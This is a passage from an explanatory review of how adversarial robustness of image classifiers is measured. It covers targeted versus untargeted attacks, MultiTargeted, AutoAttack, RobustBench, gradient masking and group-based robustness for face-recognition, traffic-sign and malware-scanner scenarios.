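In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and the 0.6% also come from different types of network: the first is for an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network, a type for which Kannan and colleagues had claimed 30.2%. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released models were not robust, but the unreleased ones remain unmeasured. Still, if 20 steps were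 too few to reveal the weakness of the released models, a test with ten steps is poor evidence that the others are robust.

Two later recommendations from Carlini and colleagues fit the case closely. Defenders should release the same model that they evaluated, and they should check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack succeed more often. (Kurakin and Goodfellow are among the co-authors of that advice, and so is Athalye.)

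The original evaluation had two faults. It ran the attack for too few steps, so its estimate of accuracy under targeted attack was wrong. Running the same attack for longer corrects that estimate. The claim also covered only targeted attacks, which more steps can't fix, because a correct figure of 27.9% would still have left robust accuracy unknown.

Only the first fault did visible damage here. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with random targets, so it could move nearly any image into nearly any class, and the attacker's goal hardly mattered. The case is good evidence against relying on short attacks, but weak evidence that targeted testing hides weaknesses, since the targeted attack exposed almost all of them once it ran long enough.

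### A stronger attack and a weaker defence

Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack able to reach chosen targets is stronger than one that can only cause errors, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists all errors.

The rule follows from what attackers and defenders claim. An attacker claims that a suitable input exists, and any input that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. A defender claims that no such input exists, so ruling out untargeted attacks also rules out targeted ones.

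Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so a paper that breaks a defence proves more if it uses targeted attacks. For the same reason, a paper that proposes a defence proves less if it tests only against targeted attacks. Its claim is weaker still if the testers chose the targets at random, because the test then covers only a sample of the possible targets. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use both kinds of attack and to say which they used.

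### Are some errors too trivial to count?

Kannan and colleagues reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet, for a reason they took from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). That paper examined eight defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images with random targets, because an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from German shepherd to Doberman. They thought such an error might be meaningless, and considered targeted attacks both harder and "a more meaningful metric".

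Using only targeted attacks made it harder for Athalye and colleagues to break the defences, but they still cut the accuracy of two ImageNet defences to 1% and 0%. These results cannot be dismissed as mere confusion between breeds of dogs. A defence that fails against targeted attacks also fails against untargeted ones, so leaving out untargeted attacks does not weaken the result.

Kannan and colleagues applied the recommendation to defences, citing it as their reason for both evaluating a defence with targeted attacks and training on those attacks. Engstrom and colleagues, again including Athalye, replied that it was advice for evaluating attacks and does not extend to training a model or showing that a defence is secure.

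The reply is logically right, but the concern about trivial errors remains. A classifier that confuses only similar dog breeds under attack fails very differently from one that mistakes dogs for aeroplanes, yet both could have a robust accuracy of 0%.

A random-target test is a poor way to separate serious errors from minor ones, though, because it ignores every reachable class the tester didn't happen to draw, regardless of how serious that error would be. In the example with five reachable classes out of 999, all five could be dangerous mistakes, and a random target would still miss them 99.5% of the time.

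Top-5 accuracy, which both ImageNet papers also report, has a similar problem. It counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest logits. A swap between two breeds then counts as correct, but so does any serious error that leaves the true class in the top five. The 27.9% for logit pairing rises to 55.4% by this measure.

Whether an error is trivial depends on what the system is for. Mistaking one dog breed for another is harmless in a photo album but a failure in an app that identifies breeds. It is therefore better to list the errors that matter for a given system and test for all of them. This goal is broader than causing one chosen error and narrower than causing any error at all.

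### Which attack is "stronger"?

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, describes a disagreement over whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner called untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, called targeted attacks "much weaker". Lindqvist tried to settle this by experiment, but the two sides had measured different things.

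When Carlini and Wagner compared targeted and untargeted attacks, they set no fixed limit on the change to the input and every attack succeeded, so the results could differ only in the size of that change. They saw an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on each class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input. In that sense, they considered targeted attacks more powerful.

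The other side was counting points. Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, had organised a contest in 2017 with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Attackers had to fool classifiers they had never seen, on 5,000 new images and within budgets of 4 to 16. For each image and each defence,

- an untargeted attack scored a point if the label was not the true one;
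- a targeted attack scored a point if the label was the assigned target;
- a defence scored a point if the label was the true one.

The same team won both attack tracks, scoring 0.78 with its untargeted attack and 0.40 with its targeted one. A targeted attack scored nothing if it made the defence assign an image to a wrong class other than the target. Calling the targeted attack "weaker" here means that it reached its goal less often, as expected for a harder goal.

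Lindqvist reads Kurakin and colleagues as saying that even "worst-case" targeted attacks are much weaker, which appears to be a misunderstanding. Carlini and Wagner use "worst case" to mean the hardest target class, whereas in the contest it meant the hardest defence. Every targeted attack had a worst score of zero, so each one failed to hit its target even once against at least one defence.

The defence scores also average over untargeted and targeted attacks, so they match none of the three measures. The winning defence was right 95.3% of the time across all attacks, but only 11.8% of the time against the attack that hurt it most. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, had ranked 24th. Even the worst-case score is too favourable to the defence, because an attacker may pick a different attack for each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it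 survives every attack, which can give a much lower figure. If one attack breaks half of the images and a second breaks the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack but 0% by this count.

Lindqvist's own experiment measured a third quantity, how accurate undefended classifiers remained after each attack. The target classes were random. In the third row below, the attack also had to give the wrong class a large lead over the others.

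| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 84.0% | 8.5% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2), large lead | 85.7% | 7.9% | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 10.9% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Single step | 46.4% | 17.6% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

Several of the attacks in Lindqvist's table probably weren't working properly. If so, the table is weak evidence for Lindqvist's conclusion that untargeted attacks are much stronger, even though it shows lower accuracy after every untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack hit random targets on every image when they ran it on their own undefended networks for the same two datasets. Every hit is an error, so accuracy should have collapsed in Lindqvist's test too. Instead it barely moved, and in one case it rose, which no attack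 that reaches wrong classes should cause. On MNIST, 40 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by exactly as much as a single step, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues treat an iterative attack's failure to beat a single-step one as a symptom of a search that has got stuck.

The dispute can be settled without an experiment. Every targeted success is also an error, so at a fixed budget ideal untargeted attacks succeed at least as often as targeted ones, and a targeted success is the greater achievement. Lindqvist then tested the proposed defence with untargeted attacks. That was the right choice regardless of the table's value, because the paper's threat model defines the attacker's goal as misclassification.

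## Using targeted attacks to measure robustness to any error

Robust accuracy counts every wrong answer against the model, and an evaluator can search for those answers with targeted attacks. She aims at one wrong class at a time and counts a success whenever the model errs, even if it doesn't give the class she aimed at. On most defended image classifiers, this finds more errors than an untargeted attack does, and the main public benchmark of robust accuracy depends on it.

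The method rests on a small piece of algebra. An altered image x′ fools the model if some wrong class t outscores the correct class y. The evaluator therefore wants the largest value of z_t − z_y over all permitted images and all wrong classes, and may take the two maxima in either order:

max over x′ of ( max over t of (z_t − z_y) ) = max over t of ( max over x′ of (z_t − z_y) ).

The left side is a single search with the margin loss, which is an ordinary untargeted attack. The right side is k − 1 separate searches, one for each wrong class. If every search found its true maximum, the two sides would be equal. Real searches follow gradients and get stuck below the maximum, and on many models this happens less often when each search targets one class.

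### One run for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues based an attack called MultiTargeted on the right side of the equation. It runs like this:

1. List the wrong classes. If there are too many, keep those with the highest logits on the unaltered image.
2. Take a class t from the list, pick a random starting point within the budget, and run PGD to raise z_t − z_y.
3. Check the prediction at every step, and keep any image that the model gets wrong.
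4. Do the same for every other class on the list, then repeat from new starting points while computing time remains.

The loss in step 2 leaves out all the other wrong classes, so a run aimed at Carla may end with the system identifying Ana as Ben. Robust accuracy still counts this as an error, so Gowal and colleagues describe MultiTargeted as an untargeted attack with an alternative loss.

Their one-dimensional example, in which ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, is easy to work through with numbers. Let class 0 be correct, let the attacker shift a single input by any δ between −1 and 1, and let

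- z1 − z0 = −1 + 0.5δ
- z2 − z0 = −1 − 1.5δ.

Class 1 is still 0.5 behind the correct class at the right edge, while class 2 is 0.5 ahead of it at the left edge. The margin loss follows class 1 to the right of zero and class 2 to the left. PGD therefore fails if both starts land on the right, which happens a quarter of the time. The MultiTargeted run aimed at class 1 always fails, but the run aimed at class 2 always succeeds, even from the right edge.

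In the harsher version of the example, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time, so about 13% of starting points lead to the error. An evaluator would need 21 random starts for a 95% chance of finding the error, while MultiTargeted still needs two runs.

Gowal and colleagues then repeated the experiment a million times using random three-class linear classifiers with weights and biases drawn from between −1 and 1. Where an error existed within the budget, ordinary PGD with two starts found it 96.16% of the time and MultiTargeted found it every time. PGD failed only on classifiers with a single wrong class in reach, where it succeeded 92.39% of the time. In one dimension, PGD can't fail when both wrong classes are in reach. Either both lie at the same end of the range and the loss rises towards that end from everywhere, or they lie at opposite ends and reaching either end produces an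 error.

With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were in reach. A good defence puts most wrong classes out of reach, so an untargeted test is most likely to miss errors on the models that have few of them.

### What the guarantee requires

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the worst case under three conditions:

- The classifier is linear, at least within the budget.
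- The permitted changes form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two permitted images is also permitted.
- There is at least one run for each of the k − 1 wrong classes.

If the logits are linear, then so is z_t − z_y, and any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum. Each run therefore finds the largest z_t − z_y for its target class t from any starting image, and the point with the largest value across all target classes is the worst case for the model.

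The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are convex, but a limit on the number of altered pixels is not. If one image differs from the original only in its first pixel and another only in its second, both meet a one-pixel limit, but the image halfway between them differs in both pixels and exceeds it. Gowal and colleagues drew two-dimensional examples with non-convex budgets in which ordinary PGD is more likely than MultiTargeted to find the worst case, even for a linear classifier. When they shifted the input slightly, MultiTargeted became more likely to find it.

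Deep networks break the first condition. Even if the reachable images form a convex set, the logits the network produces from them may not. A run aimed at the right target class can then stop at a local maximum, so the method is not guaranteed to beat ordinary PGD. MultiTargeted can still be expected to do well on networks that are nearly linear within the budget. Many defended models fit this description, because earlier work had found that networks trained on attacked images tend to behave almost linearly around their training examples.

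To check this, Gowal and colleagues collected the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. If a network is nearly linear, these gradients should mostly point in a few shared directions. The gradients did so on the defended CIFAR-10 networks, but much less on a defended MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

### Equal computing time

The experiments on trained networks gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. On four CIFAR-10 models, additional restarts eventually stopped lowering accuracy under ordinary PGD, while MultiTargeted with a single start per class lowered accuracy further than PGD with hundreds of restarts. Targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes clearly beat PGD on three of the four models. The differences in final accuracy are small. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, 180 PGD runs of 1,000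 steps each left an accuracy of 44.51%, and the same number of steps divided among separate target classes left 44.05%.

Xie and colleagues (2018) released an ordinary network and one with extra layers for filtering out adversarial noise, having trained both on attacks with random targets. On ImageNet, the filtering network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two did equally well under MultiTargeted.

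Gowal and colleagues suggest an explanation. Xie and colleagues had shown that the filtering network resists attacks with random targets better, so an attack can probably reach fewer wrong classes, which is when ordinary PGD misses the most errors. If that is right, the extra layers made it harder to produce a chosen error but no harder to produce an error of some kind, although an ordinary untargeted attack would have made both seem harder.

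### AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein packaged these ideas into a test that works without tuning. They blamed many inflated robustness claims on badly chosen step sizes and on reliance on a single kind of attack, so their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | Aims at | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any error | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | nine wrong classes, one at a time | 100 steps per class |
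| FAB | nine wrong classes, one at a time | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | any error | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one limit of the budget to the other. At a series of checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far.

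FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes, instead of using the whole budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, reads the model's scores, and keeps the changes that help.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein use the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, partly to limit computation. An untargeted FAB attack has to compute the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. A targeted one needs only the boundary between the target and the correct class, so with a fixed number of targets, the computation no longer grows with the number of classes. But nine is a small sample of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, and it would leave out the successful targets that Melamed and colleagues found, which ranked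 18th and 52nd.

### A loss that ignores scale

The margin loss avoids some of the weaknesses of cross-entropy, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and in principle extreme scaling could disrupt it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) is the highest logit of all and z_(3) the third highest. For Ana's unaltered photograph, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If someone multiplies every logit by 1,000, or adds 1,000 to each, it stays at −0.5. With the patterned glasses on, the logits were 3.5, 3.8 and 1.4, and the value rises to 0.3/2.4 = 0.125. As with the margin, a value above zero means an error.

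The targeted form replaces the highest other logit with the target's logit z_t, but it also needs a new denominator. Suppose the attack aims at Carla, who ranks third. With the old denominator, the value would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, and it would remain exactly −1 for as long as Ana ranked first and Carla third. A constant has no slope, so the search could not start. Croce and Hein use the average of the third and fourth logits instead:

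targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

If a fourth colleague has a logit of 0, the value for Carla is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it changes with her logit. Like MultiTargeted, this loss only requires the target's logit to exceed the correct class's.

An untargeted APGD attack left an average accuracy of 48.53% with the DLR loss and 49.46% with the margin loss across 43 defended models. These averages are close, but on individual models the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR, and at most 5 points less.

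### Four defences under different attacks

Zhang and Xu (2020) proposed adversarial interpolation training and reported that their CIFAR-10 model kept 68.7% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein tested this model and dozens of others, three of which are useful comparisons: the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues; a model by Pang and colleagues (2020), trained with a substitute for cross-entropy; and one by Xiao and colleagues (2020), whose network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. All figures are percentage accuracies, with a perturbation budget of about 8 out of 255.

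| | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and Xu | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 90.25 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Originally reported under attack | 47.04 | 68.7 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| Cross-entropy, any error | 44.75 | 71.40 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| DLR, any error | 46.03 | 49.40 | 0.49 | 31.27 |
| DLR, nine targets | 44.28 | 37.54 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB, nine targets | 44.75 | 38.99 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
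| Square Attack | 53.10 | 66.88 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack (without the untargeted DLR run) | 44.04 | 36.45 | 0.00 | 18.50 |

For Zhang and Xu's model, the cross-entropy attack left 71.40% robust accuracy, so a reader who checked the published figure with that attack would have thought it conservative. Switching to the DLR loss, while still aiming for any error, lowered accuracy by 22 points. Targeting each wrong class lowered it by another 12, and the other attacks in the ensemble by about one more, to 36.45%, little more than half the published figure.

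An untargeted attack could also have achieved most of this drop in accuracy. The untargeted version of FAB, which estimates the distance to every class boundary at each step and moves towards the nearest, left a robust accuracy of 40.36%. So the untargeted DLR attack probably did worse because it aimed for whichever wrong class scored highest, and an attack that chooses among the classes better has less need for a separate run on each one.

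### Gradient masking

A defence that withstood earlier attacks can fail against a stronger one because the earlier attacks searched badly. Sometimes, though, the earlier attacks failed because the model masks its gradients. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about such a defence can still find a usable search direction by using a different loss or by querying the model and observing its outputs.

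Pang and colleagues' model looks like a clear case of gradient masking. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered its accuracy, while the DLR attack lowered it drastically, with almost no difference between the untargeted version and the one that targeted nine classes. Even Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, did far better than the white-box attack with cross-entropy. Since a white-box attack has access to those scores and more, this means that the gradients are misleading its search. The same comparison suggests that Zhang and Xu's model probably masks its gradients too, but to a lesser degree.

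A better loss is of limited help against Xiao and colleagues' model. Croce and Hein explain that the network's output changes discontinuously with the image, so gradients are a poor guide to the effect of a larger step. FAB found no errors, and Square Attack was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it lowered the accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so AutoAttack's 18.50% was still a considerable overestimate.

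Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable component, never falling more than 12 points short of the best attack, while the cross-entropy attack fell short by as much as 89.

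### How much the aim contributes

Croce and Hein also compared the targeted and untargeted forms of DLR. Outside MNIST, the targeted form, aimed at nine classes, gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models. The exception was Xiao and colleagues' model. The median reduction in accuracy was about 2.5 points. Seven models, all for CIFAR-10, had reductions of more than five points, the largest being 12.48.

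The comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack took 900 steps per image across nine targets, while the untargeted attack took 500 across five restarts. Some of the gain may come from the extra runs. Equal-effort tests by Gowal and colleagues suggest that most of it doesn't, since further restarts had stopped helping ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, but those tests did not include Zhang and Xu's model.

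On MNIST, the order mostly reverses. The untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models, despite using fewer steps, and the targeted attack was stronger on two. On the remaining model, both reduced accuracy to zero. The differences were at most 1.41 points. Gowal and colleagues had found the same reversal on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, where PGD left 88.21% accuracy and MultiTargeted left 88.43% for the same effort. They attribute it to the lack of linearity that their gradient test had shown. On such an uneven surface, trying many starting points matters more than picking the right class, and dividing the effort among nine targets leaves fewer starting points for each. On a smaller, more nearly linear MNIST model, MultiTargeted was again stronger. The reversal matters little in practice for AutoAttack, because Square Attack did at least as well as either form of DLR on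 all nine models.

Randomised defences are the other exception. They add a random component to the classifier, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. Croce and Hein attacked them with untargeted losses only, averaging 20 gradients at each step to smooth out the randomness. Cross-entropy beat DLR in all nine of their tests, which covered six models, three of them at two budgets. In one test it left 7.19% accuracy, compared with 12.63% for DLR. An image that has only just crossed the boundary may be back on the correct side on the next run, and raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first error. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary. They didn't test the targeted DLR loss, so the results don't show whether separate targets would have helped.

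### What RobustBench reports

AutoAttack became the standard through *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run the full version on every model that claims robustness to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. Their tutorial shows how the attacks combine, using two of the four on 50 images. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly before any attack. The cross-entropy attack makes it misclassify 19 of those, and the DLR attack makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%.

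The benchmark's list of downloadable models, whose newest entries date from 2024, has these at the top:

| Data | Budget (of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test scored 59.53% at the same budget. Defences have therefore made real progress, under a much stricter test than their designers used to apply. Models with ordinary training score 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

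The RobustBench website labels its CIFAR-10 ranking "Untargeted, AutoAttack", although two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted. "Untargeted" refers to what counts as a success, which is any wrong class. The published score doesn't show which wrong class each image ended in, so it can't be used to work out how often an attacker could reach a chosen class.

There is some disagreement about how far a fixed set of attacks can be trusted. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that testing a defence only against attacks not designed for it is "of very limited utility". Croce and colleagues argue that robustness can mostly be estimated accurately without attacks adapted to each defence, as long as the models meet certain conditions. They admit to their benchmark only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time, and run no optimisation while classifying.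 They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks and show the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which partly meets the objection. AutoAttack's accuracy figure for a model by Xiao and colleagues was more than ten points too high, which is a good reason to keep accepting these attacks.

### Better losses since AutoAttack

AutoAttack is slow, so later researchers have looked for single attacks that come close to it. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) observe that no loss is best on every model, so they switch between losses during a single run. This beat the same attack using any one loss throughout on all 25 models they tried.

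*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of cross-entropy's weakness is due to rounding error. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the useful part of the gradient raises the runner-up relative to the leading class. Its weight is c(1 − p), where p is the probability of the leading class and c is a factor by which the attacker first multiplies all the logits. A large c pushes p so close to 1 that the weight rounds to zero, while a very small c makes the weight small directly.

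With two classes, the weight is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), where t is the gap between the larger and smaller logits after scaling. The weight peaks at t ≈ 1.28, so the best scaling produces that gap. At t = 10, the weight is about 600 times smaller than at its peak. An earlier version of the method scaled the logits so that t was always 1. Yu and colleagues instead recompute the best scaling at every step, with separate formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks, and for before and after each attack succeeds.

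They tested the loss in untargeted runs of 100 steps. On the CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had rounded to zero, accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.12% under the rescaled loss, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. So rounding error explains nearly all of cross-entropy's overestimate of that model's robustness. But the recomputation adds little to the simpler rule. It never lowered accuracy by as much as 0.2 points more, and it did slightly worse on the two ImageNet models.

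An attack with precise gradients can still miss errors if it searches in a poor direction. On a model trained with MMA, which tries to push the class boundaries away from each training image, Yu and colleagues' new loss left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack left it at 39.76%. AutoAttack takes at least 4,900 steps, which may explain part of the difference. But Croce and Hein had tested another network trained with MMA, and the untargeted DLR attack left its accuracy at 50.26%, while the version aimed at nine classes left it at 41.74%. So most of the seven points that the new loss missed are probably errors that an attack has to target individually.

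## Goals that lie between one class and any error

Many attackers need a particular kind of error but not one particular class. A malware writer needs a virus scanner to classify a program as harmless, and gains nothing if the scanner labels it as another kind of malware and blocks it. A student who wants to open the gradebook through a face-recognition login has to be recognised as a member of staff, but it doesn't matter which one. Someone who tampers with a speed-limit sign to make self-driving cars brake suddenly doesn't care whether the cars classify it as "stop" or "no entry".

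### A goal as a set of pairs

All of these goals fit one description. Let G be a set of pairs (s, t), where s is the true class of an input and t is the class the model predicts. An attack on an input of class s succeeds if the model assigns it some class t such that (s, t) is in G. With k classes,

- an untargeted attack has all k(k − 1) pairs in which s and t differ;
- a targeted attack on class t has the k − 1 pairs that end in t;
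- a group goal has some other selection, such as every pair that leads from a set S of source classes to a set T of target classes.

The student's goal has students in S and staff in T. The malware author's goal has a single target, and its sources are only malicious files. This restriction matters even for a scanner with just two classes, because the scanner can make two kinds of error and the malware author wants only one of them.

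Group goals can also keep confusion between dog breeds from counting as a successful attack. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, to merge ImageNet's classes into coarser ones. To succeed, an attack then has to move the prediction out of the coarse class.

As with single targets, an input that resists every error also resists every group goal. But a model's average robustness to a group goal can be lower than its robust accuracy over the whole test set, because the group score covers only inputs from S. A model with 60% robust accuracy overall might have only 30% on photographs of students, and its robustness to the student's goal could then be as low as 30%.

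### Braking cars and bank vaults

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, put such goals into a formal experiment, modelled on those that cryptographers use to define security. (Three of them had also worked on the printed glasses.) It runs like this:

1. A generator draws a set of inputs.
2. The attacker, who has white-box access, returns altered versions of some or all of them.
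3. For each altered input, the experiment records the pair (true class, predicted class).
4. The attacker wins if every change is within the budget and the recorded set of pairs is on a list of winning sets, which the experimenter fixed beforehand.

Group-based robustness is the probability that the attacker loses. If the generator draws one input at a time, every winning set contains a single pair, and the list is the goal G from above.

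In the traffic-sign scenario, the attacker alters signs that set or lift a speed limit. The attack succeeds if the model classifies an altered sign as "stop", "no entry" or "no vehicles", or as a speed limit of at most half the real one. A 20 km/h sign therefore has three possible targets, while a 120 km/h sign has seven, because limits of 20, 30, 50 and 60 km/h also count.

The bank vault example shows why the list contains sets of pairs. The vault opens only if three different members of staff give permission, so a gang of burglars needs three successful impersonations, each of a different staff member. A success rate per photograph can't capture this, because the burglars succeed or fail as a group.

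### Do the usual measures already cover this?

Lin and colleagues trained 43-class traffic-sign classifiers on attacked images. For each combination of network type and budget, they trained 100 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the copies' group-based robustness in the braking scenario with their ordinary accuracy, robustness to untargeted attacks and robustness to targeted attacks. Most correlations were weak or negligible, with coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4. In most combinations, group-based robustness also varied more from copy to copy than the other measures did.

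So an evaluator choosing between two copies with similar robust accuracy can't rely on that figure to pick the one that better resists this attack. The experiment is weaker evidence about choosing between very different defences, because copies of one network trained in the same way get similar scores on the usual measures, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be low.

In a second test, Lin and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the attacker's goal. They took a face-recognition model for 60 people, which had 45.43% robust accuracy against adversarial glasses, and drew many random pairs of attacker and victim groups. The model's group-based robustness varied widely, even between groups of the same size, so a single published robustness figure could be far too high or too low for a particular bank.

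### Attacking a whole set at once

Lin and colleagues measure group-based robustness thoroughly, with one targeted attack for each class in T. This is slow for a large set, while a single random target misses most of the opportunities. They therefore designed two losses that cover the whole set in one run. Leaving out a tiny constant that breaks ties, these are

- MDMAX = the sum, over all classes i outside T, of max(0, z_i − highest logit in T);
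- MDMUL = the sum, over all targets t in T, of ln( Σ max(0, z_i − z_t) ), where the inner sum is over all classes i outside T.

Suppose Carla and a fourth colleague, Dana, both have access to the server room, and Ana's photograph gets logits of 5 for Ana, 3 for Ben, 1 for Carla and 0 for Dana. MDMAX compares Ana and Ben with Carla, the higher-scoring target, so its loss is 4 + 2 = 6. MDMUL also compares them with Dana, which gives 5 + 3 = 8, and adds the logarithms of the two sums, so its loss is ln 6 + ln 8 ≈ 3.87. The attack lowers the loss until either target outscores everyone outside the target set, at which point MDMAX is zero and MDMUL is minus infinity.

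The two losses weight the targets differently. MDMAX optimises only for the target that currently leads, so it can keep optimising for one the attack cannot reach, much as an untargeted attack can. The derivative of ln a is 1/a, so MDMUL gives the most weight to the target with the smallest gap but still gives some to the others.

The table gives the success rates of the two losses as multiples of those of the two simple methods. The ranges cover different models, budgets and groups.

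| Data | Targets per input | Relative to one attack per target | Relative to one random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3–7 | 0.62–1.04 | 1.04–2.56 |
| Faces | 10–50 | 0.30–1.21 | 1.19–6.22 |
| ImageNet | 10–50 | 0.62–1.15 | 7.37–41.53 |

For a batch of 64 faces and 50 targets, MDMAX took 15 seconds and the thorough method took 846. Lin and colleagues call the success rates "comparable or slightly lower", but that understates the gap in one case, where the new losses found less than a third as many errors as the thorough method. The new losses are a good choice for an attacker with little time, or for training, where the defender has to generate many attacks, but an evaluator should still use the thorough method.

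For the vault, the burglars also have to decide who should impersonate whom. Lin and colleagues ranked the burglar–staff pairs by estimated difficulty, for example by how far the target's logit lagged behind before the attack. With the best ranking, the burglars needed 12% to 49% as many attempts on faces as they would in random order, and 1% to 9% as many on ImageNet, whose classes stood in for a larger list of people. The paper motivates the ranking with an alarm that goes off after a few failures, but each "attempt" is a white-box computation that burglars with the model's weights could run on their own computers, so the ranking saves computing time.

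### Training against a set

The defence in *Group-based Robustness* changes adversarial training, in which the defender trains a model on attacked inputs generated during the training itself. Usually the model learns to give every attacked input its correct label. But a bank loses nothing if its camera mistakes one burglar for another, so Lin and colleagues penalise only the errors that open the vault. Each training batch has two parts:

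- unaltered inputs from all classes, on which the model learns the correct labels as usual;
- inputs from the source classes S, attacked with MDMUL, on which the model pays a penalty only if a class in T outscores every class outside T.

They started with a face-recognition model that had already been trained for five epochs (passes through the training data) using Wu and colleagues' hardening method (2020), and added one epoch of their own training. For a fair comparison, they also trained for a sixth epoch with the original method. They drew four random sets of five burglars and five staff. The table shows how often the vault stayed shut when one burglar could impersonate several people in turn.

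| Burglars and staff | Original, five epochs | Original, six epochs | Group training as the sixth epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 25% | 31% | 89% |
| Set 2 | 27% | 38% | 65% |
| Set 3 | 84% | 55% | 97% |
| Set 4 | 73% | 68% | 84% |

The headline claim is that robustness rose by up to 3.52 times, which appears to refer to the increase from 25% to 89%. Compared with the model given equal training, the increase is about 2.9 times, which is still large, and robustness improved in every set. Average accuracy on unaltered faces stayed at 98% or 99%. Accuracy on the staff in set 1 dropped from 95% to 92%, a difference of one photograph out of 38.

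Lin and colleagues don't report how well the new models resist errors outside the goal. Each model is also specific to its own lists of burglars and staff, so they had to train four.

### When some errors cost more than others

A set of pairs only divides errors into important and irrelevant ones. A cost matrix C assigns each pair a number, C(s, t), for the harm done when the model mistakes class s for class t. A model with higher robust accuracy can still be more dangerous than one with lower robust accuracy if the errors it does make are more harmful.

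Take a scanner that sorts files into harmless programs, adware and ransomware, and blocks the last two. The costs are made up for the example:

| True class | Predicted harmless | Predicted adware | Predicted ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adware | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ransomware | 100 | 1 | 0 |

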